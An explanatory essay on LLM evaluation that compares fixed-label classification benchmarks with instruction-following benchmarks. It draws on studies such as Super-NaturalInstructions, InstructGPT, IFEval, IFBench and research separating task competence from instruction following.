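# Do instruction-based benchmarks reveal capabilities that fixed-label classification benchmarks miss?

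## What fixed-label tests and instruction tests measure

A language model benchmark is a standardised set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Developers report benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers and policymakers use them to judge what the model is good for. In a fixed-label benchmark, every answer must come from a set the designers chose in advance, and the score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. In an instruction benchmark, the model gets a task in ordinary language and usually writes its own answer, which a person or a program grades. A common argument for instruction benchmarks is that they reveal abilities that fixed-label benchmarks miss.

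In the simplest fixed-label test, a model labels a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. One such sentence might be "The second half drags, and the ending throws away everything the first hour built." SST-2 uses this task, with about 67,000 labelled sentences for training and 1,800 for testing. It is one of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) collected in *GLUE*. With two balanced labels, random guessing would score about 50%.

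The same sentence can become a multiple-choice question. What does the reviewer object to? (A) the acting, (B) the pacing and the ending, (C) the music, or (D) the ticket price. The answer set is still closed, but it now changes with every question. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) defines a multiple-choice question as one with a correct choice and distractors, which are plausible wrong answers meant to catch misunderstandings. The definition excludes ordinary classification because its labels stay the same from item to item or its wrong answers aren't misleading. This section groups the two formats together when comparing them with free writing, because both include the right answer among the options.

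An instruction test might instead ask the model to "Write the director a two-sentence summary of this complaint." The model has no list of labels to choose from, and thousands of different replies would be acceptable. It has to work out what the reviewer disliked, phrase it appropriately for the director, and stop after two sentences. A model may have the task competence (it knows what the complaint is) but still fail at instruction following by writing five sentences.

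### How evaluators read a label

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Evaluators have used four methods to convert those probabilities into a label such as "negative".

The oldest way to run a fixed-label test uses a trained classifier output. With BERT and similar models, researchers added a small output layer with one slot per label, trained the model on labelled examples, and took the slot with the highest probability as the answer. Such a model can give probability only to the available options, as *Look at the Text* (2024) points out, so it cannot refuse or ramble.

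GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, came without such a layer. It continued text, and it followed instructions so poorly that its continuations were hard to interpret, so evaluators scored the likelihood of each option instead. They show the model the question without the options, append one candidate answer at a time, and pick the candidate with the highest probability. Long answers lose out under this rule, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, list the usual corrections. Write $q$ for the question, $a_i$ for a candidate answer and $u$ for the bare prompt "Answer:". The raw score is $\ln P(a_i \mid q)$. Evaluators may divide it by the number of tokens or characters in $a_i$, or they may use

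$$\ln \frac{P(a_i \mid q)}{P(a_i \mid u)}$$

which measures how far the question raises the probability of an answer above what it would have been anyway. No correction helps with an option like "none of the above", since the model never sees the other candidates.

A third method shows the model all the options with letters attached and takes the most probable letter. This is closer to a human exam and can give a capable model a very different score. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, published scores for Llama 3 8B are 60.2 by option likelihood and 78.6 by option letter, both with 25 worked examples in the prompt. Gu and colleagues conclude that a model's score on this test, reported on its own, is generally uninterpretable. They still use the likelihood method for small models and models early in training, which cannot yet handle the lettered format.

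The last method lets the model write its answer and then parses the letter from the text. Researchers adopted it because chat models often open with "Sure" or decline to answer, so the most probable first letter may differ from the letter they go on to give. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared first-letter and written answers on MMLU, a four-option exam across 57 subjects. For the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the two disagreed on 51.4% of questions, and the model scored 34.9 by first letter and 41.0 by written answer. For the stronger Mixtral, they disagreed on 9.0% of questions and the scores differed by 0.4 points, so this error probably matters much less for current models.

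Parsing can also introduce errors. Reasoning models write long working before they answer, and they may box the answer, give the option's text instead of its letter, or switch answers partway through. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, applied five extraction rules to the MMLU output of five such models. Under the strictest rule, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored higher than the 32-billion-parameter one. When the researchers gave each model its own working and had it complete the line "Answer:", the larger model rose from 82.1 under its best rule to 87.1 and ranked first. How often a rule fails also depends on which model wrote the text. *ABCD* (2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro, a harder ten-option successor to MMLU, the first extraction rule found an answer in over 95% of most models' outputs but in only 70–80% for two DeepSeek models. When that rule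 finds nothing, the usual MMLU-Pro code falls back on the last stand-alone letter from A to J, which can be the word "I".

### How graders score free text

Free text needs a different kind of scoring rule, and six are in wide use:

- Exact match: the answer must equal a stored string, which works for "negative" and for little that is much longer.
- Program check: code tests a property it can verify, such as whether the note to the director has two sentences.
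- Reference answer: a word-overlap formula, or a language model, compares the reply with a known good one.
- Rubric: the grader works through written criteria, for instance "mentions the ending".
- LLM judge: another language model marks the reply or picks the better of two, with biases of its own.
- Human preference: people read two replies and vote for one.

These overlap in practice (an LLM judge may apply a rubric), and researchers have relied heavily on the first. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Free response was the most common answer format, used at least in part by 46.4% of the benchmarks, compared with 40.0% for multiple choice. Yet 81.3% used exact match for at least some of their scoring, while 17.1% used an LLM judge and 13.0% used human ratings, so even free responses often had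 to match a set answer.

### Closed or open, familiar or unseen

The two kinds of test can differ in two properties that vary separately, though debates about them tend to merge the two. One is the answer space, meaning whether the model picks from a closed set or writes freely. The other is whether the model has trained on that kind of task. A task is unseen only if its kind was absent from the model's training on tasks, so a new example of a familiar task does not qualify. For example, a classifier trained on 67,000 SST-2 sentences is tested on new sentences, but the task is familiar.

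A test can have closed answers and still use an unseen task. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) collected 1,616 tasks, each with a written definition, and held 12 categories of task out of training. Six of those categories are scored by exact match, and most of their tasks are ordinary label tasks. In one, the model reads two sentences and must reply "1" if the first implies the second and "0" otherwise. In another, it must reply "A" or "B", and the instructions give "(A)", with brackets, as an example of a wrong answer. The model writes its reply freely, but the set of acceptable replies is as closed as in GLUE.

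IFEval and WildBench are open-ended tests. IFEval consists of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as using a keyword at least three times. WildBench takes its tasks from requests that real users sent to chatbots.

| | Familiar task | Unseen task |
|---|---|---|
| Closed answers | GLUE, for a classifier trained on its examples | Label tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions |
| Open answers | IFEval, for a model trained on similar constraints | Real user requests, as in WildBench, where they are of a new kind |

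The columns are less certain than the rows, because whether a task is unseen depends on the model as well as the test, and companies seldom publish their training data. In 2022, the *Super-NaturalInstructions* team could not tell whether InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, had trained on tasks that overlapped with theirs. Real user requests also mix seen and unseen tasks, and many are routine. Still, the grid shows that comparing GLUE with a set of user requests changes both properties at once. If a model does well on one and badly on the other, the result alone cannot show whether the open answer or the new task was responsible.

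The field moved from fixed-label tests to instruction tests in stages. GLUE was designed to encourage models that shared linguistic knowledge across tasks, but it still supplied training data for every task. Models with trained classifier outputs soon scored so high that a harder successor, SuperGLUE, replaced it. GPT-3 then performed tasks from a prompt with a few examples, without further training. Around 2022, developers began to train models on large collections of written instructions, which led naturally to testing them on instructions that were not in the training data. *Super-NaturalInstructions* also had models write their answers to label tasks, whereas two earlier projects, FLAN and T0, had ranked the options by likelihood. Once chatbots became widely used, researchers added tests of open conversation in which people or LLM judges chose between replies.

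Closed tests remained common. Balepur and colleagues count multiple choice as 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% of those on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They estimate that only 7.2% of the queries in a collection of real ChatGPT queries ask the model to evaluate or compare something, the skill they think multiple-choice questions test.

### Scores and capabilities

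A capability is what a model can do under suitable prompting, whereas a score records what it did with one prompt, in one setting, under one method of reading its answers. Capability is hard to define, and Harding and Sharadin (2024) treat it as a philosophical question in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Evaluators use working definitions. For example, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, because a single failure may come from ambiguous wording or a parsing error.

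Safety researchers emphasize how much effort the evaluator puts in. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes "capability elicitation" as looking for the score that reflects everything a model could do with better prompts, some extra training or more computing time, up to what a motivated bad actor would invest. The report cites a cybersecurity benchmark on which researchers improved performance by up to 20 times by letting the model use tools and reason step by step. It also acknowledges that there is no clear point at which to stop trying. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a capability is absent than a high score is that it is present, provided the model earned the high score by doing the task.

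A model's score can even depend on whether prompts reach it through the programmers' interface (the API) or the public chat page. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both ways. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The companies do not disclose exactly which model version answers on the chat page, so some of that gap may come from differences between models.

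Models with equal scores can have unequal capabilities. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) took test questions that the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly, and kept only the correct answers of 16 newer models. Accuracy could not distinguish the newer models, since every answer kept was correct. However, an LLM judge that compared their full written responses in pairs predicted their ability on harder questions with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that had only the scores. The method is not yet dependable, as it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten tests on earlier periods in science and mathematics. But several of the benchmarks were multiple choice, so some of the information missing from a label score was in the model's written work, which the scoring rule ignored.

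This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into a phenomenon (say, understanding film reviews), a task that stands in for it, and a metric, and ask whether the result supports the claim made about the phenomenon. Of the benchmark papers they reviewed, 53.4% offered any evidence that it did. Accuracy on SST-2 is good evidence that a model can classify such sentences as positive or negative, but much weaker evidence that it understands criticism. A score for notes to the director has a different weakness, because it combines reading, tact and counting. In 21.1% of the benchmarks, the model had to answer in a specific output format, which can itself be difficult.

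### The argument in premises

Balepur and colleagues argue that picking an answer tests validation while writing one tests generation, and that language models are not consistent between the two. This is the main reason to expect fixed-label and instruction scores to differ. They also point out that students can solve multiple-choice questions without full understanding, which shows when they have to write their own answers.

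1. Instruction tests pose new requests, so a good score on them is evidence that a model can generalise beyond the tasks it trained on. This premise concerns the columns of the table, and a test with closed answers could satisfy it too.
2. A model can earn a label score without the ability to produce the answer, and a label score can also miss an ability that the model has.
3. Graders can score free answers validly. If they cannot, a gap between the two kinds of score may be nothing more than grading error.
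4. Therefore scores on the two kinds of test carry different information about what a model can do. "Different" leaves room for classification tests to catch things that open-ended tests miss.

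## Whether instruction tests measure generalisation to new requests

The first premise concerns generalisation from some kinds of task to others. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang and colleagues set this out formally. A task $t$ has an instruction $I_t$ and a set of inputs $X_t$ with correct outputs $Y_t$. The model $M$ receives the instruction and an input $x$, and should return the matching output $y$:

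$$M(I_t, x) = y, \qquad (x, y) \in (X_t, Y_t)$$

An ordinary held-out test, such as the one in SST-2, uses new pairs $(x, y)$ from a task the model has trained on, so it measures generalisation only within that task. A cross-task test uses a task the model has not trained on, so the model has to work out what to do from the instruction $I_t$ and its general knowledge of language.

When researchers first tested whether a language model could follow written instructions for new tasks, it mostly failed. *The Turking Test* (Efrat and Levy, 2020) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the kind of instructions that crowdworkers follow when they write examples for datasets. The marking was lenient. A valid answer counted even if irrelevant text followed it, and the researchers reported results from whichever text-generation method scored better. Even so, GPT-2 produced an acceptable set of reading-comprehension questions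 only 0.2% of the time. In a task about news highlights, the instructions ruled out "why" questions and some "how" questions, but 49% of the outputs contained at least one. On the simplest task, writing the *n*th word of a sentence, GPT-2 was right 2% of the time.

Researchers then began to train models to follow instructions. Natural Instructions paired 61 tasks with long definitions written for crowdworkers. Google's FLAN used 62 tasks with instructions of about eight words each, and the BigScience collaboration trained T0 on prompts from a similar collection. All three projects trained a model on some tasks and tested it on others. The clearest example of this design is *Super-NaturalInstructions*, which has about 26 times as many tasks as Natural Instructions.

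### How a cross-task test works

Eighty-eight contributors, including students working for course credit, first collected tasks from public datasets and the intermediate steps of crowdsourcing projects, or invented their own, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. Each task has a definition (57 words on average), a few correct examples, and usually a few incorrect ones with explanations. One or two other contributors reviewed each task, typically over four to six rounds, and crowdworkers commented on the wording of the English tasks.

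Wang and colleagues then split the collection by type of task, choosing 12 test categories by hand. These contained 154 tasks, 119 of them in English. They also removed from training every task built from the same source dataset as a test task, because a model might otherwise have trained on the test sentences with a different question attached. This left 757 training tasks for the English test.

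For each test item, the model received the definition, two solved examples and the new input, so the examples as well as the definition gave it clues to the task.

Scoring had to cover both one-word labels and whole sentences. The researchers used ROUGE-L, a formula based on the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. If that sequence has $L$ words, the answer $n$ words and the reference $m$, then

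$$P = \frac{L}{n}, \qquad R = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference is "the ending feels rushed" and the model writes "the ending is rushed", they share three of their four words in the same order, so the ROUGE-L score is 0.75. When the reference and the answer are both a single word, the score is either 1 or 0, the same as accuracy. Across several models, ROUGE-L correlated closely with accuracy on label tasks (0.970) and even more closely with crowdworkers' judgements (0.998). But it can mislead on individual tasks. A model that copies a sentence it was supposed to correct gets a high score because most of the words match.

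The English results, in ROUGE-L points out of 100, were as follows:

| System | Score on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Copying the answer of a solved example | 28.5 |
| T5 (11 billion parameters), no instruction training | 30.2 |
| T0 (11 billion) | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT (175 billion) | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct (11 billion), trained on the 757 tasks | 62.0 |
| T5 (11 billion), trained on the test tasks themselves | 74.3 |

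Tk-Instruct, a version of Google's open T5 model, was not trained on any of the test tasks. Its score was 73% of the way from that of the copying baseline to that of a model trained on those tasks. Crowdworkers judged its answers at least as good as the reference answers 77% of the time.

The best evidence that instruction tests measure generalisation to new requests is that scores kept rising as models trained on more kinds of task, up to the full 757, while more examples of each task stopped helping at about 64. Variety could also make up for model size, since a smaller T5 trained on all 757 tasks scored 48.0 and nearly matched the 48.4 of a 3-billion-parameter T5 trained on 128 tasks. The models were therefore learning something that carried over from one task to another, though these results do not establish what it was.

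### Research tasks and real requests

*Super-NaturalInstructions* drew its held-out and training tasks from the same pool, which consisted mostly of tasks that language researchers had chosen to make into datasets. A model might generalise well within that pool and still handle ordinary requests badly.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, compares it with two copies of GPT-3, one trained on about a million examples from FLAN and the other on about a million from T0's data. InstructGPT started from the same GPT-3 but learned from example answers and rankings that about 40 contractors produced, mostly for prompts from OpenAI's customers. The test prompts came from other customers. When shown pairs of outputs, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's to the FLAN copy's 78% of the time and to the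 T0 copy's 79%, each plus or minus 4 points.

That comparison is not quite fair, since InstructGPT had also gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a reward for outputs that people would prefer. A better opponent is the intermediate version that had only imitated the contractors' written answers. Against this version, the FLAN copy won 29.8% of the time and the T0 copy 26.8%, so most of the gap remained when all the models had learned by imitation. But InstructGPT and its intermediate version still had a home advantage. The test prompts came from the same service as their training prompts, and customers had written many of them with earlier InstructGPT models in mind. (A second group of raters, who had produced no training data, had similar preferences, so the contractors' own taste is probably not the explanation.)

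The copies of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0 beat plain GPT-3, but only by about as much as a well-chosen prompt did. Training on dozens of instruction-based research tasks therefore carried over only partly to customers' requests. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the mix of tasks. Research datasets tend to contain tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but those two together made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, and classification alone 3.5%. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Training on customers' prompts initially made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The team greatly reduced these losses by mixing in some of GPT-3's original kind of training.

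A larger study, *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Siru Ouyang et al., 2023), found a similar mismatch. It used GPT-4 to label the tasks in 94,145 conversation excerpts from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users chose to upload, and compared them with 2,911 English-language datasets on Hugging Face, the main public repository. More than two thirds of the datasets were for question answering or text classification, while almost all the users wanted free-form text.

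A dataset and a user request can share a label but involve very different tasks. In one "analysis" dataset, the model chooses among 25 types of financial risk, while a user's "analysis" request was to explain how Robert Frost uses metaphor in "The Road Not Taken". Another user wanted a plan for driving an electric car from London to Nice, with no more than five hours at the wheel each day. GPT-4 produced an eight-day route that never left the United Kingdom. A multiple-choice question could test whether a model recognises a workable route, but GPT-4 failed when it had to construct one.

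The 7.2% estimate from Balepur and colleagues also comes from ShareGPT. It combines evaluation requests (4.3%), such as scoring a CV and explaining the marks, with comparison requests (2.9%), so true multiple-choice questions are presumably even rarer.

Newer data cover far more people. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, seeking information and writing account for nearly 80% of conversations. United Nations University's summary of that research, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, reports that users ask for information or advice in 49% of messages, ask the model to perform a task in 40%, and express something in 11%. The mix varies by country. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that writing is the most common use there, at 33% of conversations, while practical guidance makes up 15%, about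 half its global share. Another study, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), analysed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It found that conversations combining a personal disclosure with a concrete request grew over three years to a fifth or more of use.

Closed tests are still relevant to how people use models. About half of ChatGPT messages ask for information or advice, and many of those questions have a correct answer that a closed test could check. Chat logs also miss a lot of classification, because a company that sorts complaints with a language model may send it thousands a day without anyone opening a chat window. The InstructGPT team left such production traffic out of its data and used prompts from OpenAI's Playground, a page for trying models by hand. Classification is rare in conversation, but it could make up a much larger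 share of all language model use.

### High scores without reading the instruction

A more serious objection is that early models could do well on instruction tests while making little use of the instructions. If so, their scores on unseen tasks were not evidence that they could follow a new request.

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested whether models use a prompt's meaning when learning textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 prompts, and the models learned from a small number of examples with each. Proper prompts asked about entailment, with wording such as "Are we justified in saying that...?" Misleading prompts posed a different task, such as deciding whether the text was sports news. Irrelevant prompts put an unrelated remark between the two sentences,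 such as how long to boil bonito flakes for stock. Every model tested, from one with 235 million parameters up to GPT-3, learned as fast with irrelevant prompts as with proper ones.

Without any examples, T0++, the version of T0 trained on the most datasets, scored 78% on entailment both when the prompt asked "Are we justified in saying...?" and when it asked whether the text was grammatical. If it had been judging grammar, it would have answered "yes" every time, because every sentence in the test is grammatical. It would then have scored 52.7%, since "yes" is the right entailment answer only about half the time.

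The answer words mattered more than the question. A smaller version of T0 learned faster from a misleading question with "yes" and "no" as the answers than from a proper question with "cat" for yes and "dog" for no. Most models did much worse when given only the two sentences, with no other text, so they were using the prompts to some extent.

The evaluators in this experiment compared the probabilities of two answer words, so the models never had to write anything. Two sentences followed by a choice of "yes" or "no" already look like an entailment problem, and a model that had seen many similar problems could guess the task without using the question. The result is strong evidence against using closed answers to test whether a model follows instructions, but weaker evidence against open-ended tests.

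Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested the objection on *Super-NaturalInstructions* itself. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 on its tasks, but cut the definitions of classification tasks down to the list of permitted labels and deleted the definitions of most other tasks entirely. The resulting models scored almost as well on unseen tasks as models trained and tested with the full definitions. Training on incorrect solved examples also did almost no harm when each task had 50 or fewer training items.

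They then asked how much of the improvement on classification came from knowing the format. Before instruction training, 27% of the model's replies were valid labels and 12.8% were correct. After training on a single item per task, 97% were valid and 43% were correct. Picking at random from the valid labels would have been correct 42.6% of the time, so nearly all of this gain could have come from learning to answer with a label. With 200 items per task, the model reached 52% correct, and random guessing among valid labels would still account for about three quarters of the total gain.

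Format can reverse the ranking of two models. On the same classification tasks, T0 scored 34.0% and a small Tk-Instruct model scored 44.3%. T0 lost points because more than a third of its replies were not valid labels. When Kung and Peng restricted both models to the permitted labels, T0 scored 51.3% and Tk-Instruct 47.1%. T0's low original score partly reflected poor instruction following, so anyone who used the original scores to compare task competence would have ranked the models in the wrong order.

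These findings considerably weaken the claims made in 2022 but do not fully refute them. Random guessing cannot explain scores on tasks where the model writes a sentence. The two solved examples in each prompt explain those scores better, since a model can infer the task from them and ignore the definition. Wang and colleagues had tested this with a larger T5, using the same form of prompt for training and testing each time. It scored 49.3 with two examples alone, 45.0 with the definition alone and 54.3 with both, so adding the definition to the examples raised the score by 5 points. A model trained on examples alone scored only 22.4 when tested with just a definition. These models seem to have learned to read definitions only if their training required it.

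Stronger models and broader training gave different results. In Webson and Pavlick's study, T0++ did well with some absurd prompts, but it was also the only model that, when given no examples, did significantly better with proper prompts than with every other kind. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, an early open chat model trained on an OpenAI model's answers, without training it further. Simplifying the task definitions lowered its score by 3.4 points on classification and 9.6 on tasks that called for written text. The comparison isn't quite even, because the simplified classification prompts still listed the labels, while most of the other prompts lost their whole definition. Still, the result fits the idea that free-form answers are better at showing whether a model has used its instructions.

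IFEval, which uses programs to check whether responses meet set constraints, gives clearer evidence about later models. If a prompt asks for a response in capitals, a model that ignores the request will nearly always fail, because there is no short list of labels to guess from. By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters, not much larger than GPT-2, were scoring above 80% on it. The claim that language models do not use their instructions was reasonable in 2021 but is no longer a good general objection to instruction tests.

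### How novelty wears out

IFEval has a different weakness: its requests are no longer new. Its prompts, published in 2023, draw on only 25 types of constraint. Some limit length, and others require certain keywords, letter case or a format such as a bulleted list. Evaluators can count the constraints one by one, or count a prompt as passed only if the response meets all of them. The second measure is stricter, since a model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each constraint will pass a prompt with three constraints only 73% of the time. Scores can also be "strict" or "loose", where the loose version allows for an introductory line or some bold type, but neither version measures the quality of the content.

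IFEval's twenty-five types of constraint are few enough to train on directly. The technical report for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B describes combining synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's list. Such training can raise the score even if no test prompts leak. Fixed-label tests have the more familiar problem of leaked questions. Balepur and colleagues mention that GPT-3 had already seen 45% of the test set of RACE, a reading exam. A developer can remove leaked questions from the training data and still leave in thousands of new examples of the same kinds of request.

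Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built IFBench to test how well the skill measured by IFEval carries over to new constraints. They wrote 58 new types of constraint, some based on users' suggestions. One requires two declarative sentences for every question, and another requires every *n*th word to be in French. They added these to 300 real user requests that had never been public, and people checked that each constraint made sense with its request. Otherwise the task and scoring method were the same as in IFEval. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50%, and OpenAI's o3 did better. These scores date from mid-2025, several generations of models ago, so they are weak evidence of what the best systems can do now.

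The team also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, using the checking programs to determine the reward. They trained on IFEval's 25 constraint types and 29 new ones, none of which appears in IFBench.

| Model | IFEval, before and after training | IFBench, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 81.1 → 92.2 | 25.5 → 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 → 89.1 | 31.3 → 45.9 |
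| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 → 74.5 | 16.7 → 44.6 |

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two tests that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints, learning those constraints and not the general skill. The gap alone does not prove this, because the team deliberately chose difficult constraints. Keeping a two-to-one ratio of statements to questions is harder than avoiding commas, whatever a model has trained on. Tülu's scores of 81.1 and 25.5 differ partly because one test is harder.

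The training experiments are more convincing because they kept the test the same and changed only the training. In one, models practised constraints such as "at most N sentences" with N between 20 and 40, and were then tested on IFEval with values from 1 to 20. They consistently did worse than models trained on the test range, so even a new number in a familiar instruction affected performance. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better. Another experiment added progressively more of IFEval's own constraint types to the training data. IFEval scores were highest when all of them were included, while IFBench scores barely changed.

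The last column of the table gives more reason for hope, because all three models improved on constraint types they had never practised, by at least as many points as on familiar ones. Varied training produced a skill that carried over to new cases, as it did with the 757 tasks of *Super-NaturalInstructions*. A test of new instructions can therefore detect real generalisation, and IFEval presumably did so in 2023.

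IFBench is likely to become less informative in the same way. Two papers on training models to follow instructions, *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), already use it as a test alongside IFEval, which gives other developers a reason to raise their scores on it. The test prompts were new when the benchmark appeared, but Pyatkin and colleagues published all 58 constraint types and the programs that check them. If a developer trained a newer model on those types, a high IFBench score is not evidence that the model can handle new requests.

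## Knowing the answer versus doing what was asked

A model can score low on a new task because it cannot do the task or because it does not follow the instruction. Researchers can separate the two by giving the model the same input twice and changing only the instruction. If the model solves the problem under the usual instruction but gives the same answer when the instruction asks for a different one, lack of skill is unlikely to explain the failure.

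### Same input, different instruction

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) ran this experiment in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*. They tested five models with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters from Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 family on three tasks, with three datasets for each.

| Task | Datasets (number of items) | Usual instruction | Changed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | RACE-Middle (1,436), ARC-Challenge (1,165), OpenBookQA (500) | Pick the correct option | Pick an incorrect option |
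| Sentiment | Multi-class Sentiment (3,276), Rotten Tomatoes (1,066), FinancialPhraseBank (197) | Report the sentiment | Report the opposite sentiment |
| Maths word problems | MAWPS (355), Calc-asdiv-a (1,218), MultiArith (180) | Give the answer | Give twice the answer |

They wrote three versions of each instruction and averaged the results. In both conditions they compared the model's output with the original correct answer, so a match under the changed instruction normally means the model did the usual task anyway.

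Let $y$ be the original correct answer, $\hat{y}^{s}$ the model's answer under the standard instruction and $\hat{y}^{c}$ its answer under the changed one. The failure rate is

$$P(\hat{y}^{c} = y \mid \hat{y}^{s} = y) = \frac{\text{items where both answers equal } y}{\text{items where } \hat{y}^{s} = y}$$

On Multi-class Sentiment, a set of short informal texts such as social media comments, the smallest model got 88.1% right under the standard instruction, or about 2,885 of 3,276. When told to report the opposite, it still gave the true sentiment for about 2,762 of those 2,885, a failure rate of 95.7%. An ordinary accuracy score would have rated this model as good at the task and shown nothing wrong. (These counts are approximate, because they come from averages over the three wordings.)

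The 27-billion-parameter model's results show why the formula leaves out items that the model got wrong the first time. Under the changed instruction, it gave the true sentiment for about 327 texts, an apparent failure rate of 10%. But it had classified only about 81 of those correctly under the standard instruction. It had misclassified the other 246, so it presumably followed the changed instruction by reversing its own wrong answer, which produced the true sentiment. Its failure rate is therefore 81 out of 2,956, or 2.7%.

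The next table gives standard accuracy followed by the failure rate, both in per cent, for one dataset from each task.

| Model size | RACE-Middle | Multi-class Sentiment | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 70.2 / 95.7 | 88.1 / 95.7 | 8.7 / 60.7 |
| 2B | 81.1 / 98.0 | 89.8 / 89.8 | 5.9 / 21.5 |
| 4B | 90.6 / 80.7 | 90.0 / 29.5 | 48.3 / 19.9 |
| 9B | 92.8 / 25.1 | 89.3 / 20.0 | 78.3 / 5.2 |
| 27B | 95.0 / 4.2 | 90.2 / 2.7 | 97.0 / 17.7 |

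The sentiment column is the clearest evidence that knowing the answer and doing what was asked are two abilities. As model size increased, accuracy rose only from 88% to 90%, while the failure rate fell from 96% to 3%. On RACE-Middle, a reading exam for schoolchildren, the failure rate fell from 96% to 4%.

MultiArith is an exception to the trend. The largest model was the most accurate, but it repeated the original answer on about 31 of the 175 problems it could solve, compared with about 7 of 141 for the 9B model. The dataset is small and the largest model's rate varied with the wording (a standard deviation of 8.8 points), so I would not draw a general conclusion from this result. The trend also reversed on two of the sentiment sets, where the 9B model failed more often than the 4B one. On FinancialPhraseBank, the 9B model's average failure rate was 57%, with a standard deviation of 47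 points across three wordings, so whether it followed the instruction depended heavily on how the researchers phrased it.

The maths results also need more caution because the formula counts only repeats of the original answer as failures. If a model should double 12 but writes 17, it hasn't followed the instruction, yet the formula doesn't count this as a failure. The 2B model's low failure rate on MultiArith, based on about 11 problems, is therefore weak evidence that it was doubling its answers.

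### A closed answer set can expose the failure

Two of the three tasks, multiple choice and sentiment, used fixed labels. Farajidizaji and Raina took the most probable permitted letter or label as the answer, so the models wrote no free text on these tasks. The changed instruction still plainly exposed the failure. In the terms of the earlier grid, the researchers kept the closed answers and replaced a familiar task with a less familiar one.

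This weakens the case for instruction benchmarks in one respect. An evaluator can often test whether a model follows its instructions by reusing an old classification dataset and changing the request, without an LLM judge.

Li, Yan and colleagues ran a similar experiment earlier, in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (2023). They told GPT-4 and other models which word to output for each label in nine two-label datasets, including SST-2. Some words were natural ("positive" for a positive review), some were arbitrary ("foo" and "bar"), and some were reversed ("negative" for a positive review). GPT-4 did almost as well with arbitrary words as with natural ones, but its average score with reversed words was close to random guessing.

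That average combines very different results across tasks. When the labels were reversed, GPT-4 lost only 5 points on SST-2 but 99 points on SICK, a textual entailment dataset, so it must have given the usual SICK label almost every time. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 rose above chance but stayed 24.3 points below its score with natural labels. They suggest that reversing a label is harder when finding it takes more reasoning. Whatever the cause, a model may follow a reversed instruction on one task but not on another, so a result from one task is a poor guide to the others.

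The Qwen3.5 study covers only one model family, and its largest model is small by current standards. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning mode and, for maths, told them to return only the final answer, which left little room to solve a problem before doubling the result. The requests are also artificial. A teacher writing a quiz may want a wrong answer, but hardly anyone needs the opposite of a review's sentiment. Such requests test whether an instruction can override a habit, but most everyday requests don't conflict with one.

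### Larger models and reasoning models

Larger models also lose accuracy when an instruction changes what they should do with an answer. *KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) used multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions from five existing benchmarks. Models had to find the correct answer and then follow a simple instruction, such as to print the answer backwards, add one to it if it was a number, or sort only the incorrect options. They could reason before answering, and a program checked for an exact match.

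GPT-4o scored 81% when it only had to print the correct letter. Across the modified tasks, its score fell by an average of 29 points, or 36% of its original score. Llama 3.1 405B started slightly higher, at 83%, but lost 41% of its score. Smaller models lost more, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 losing 68%.

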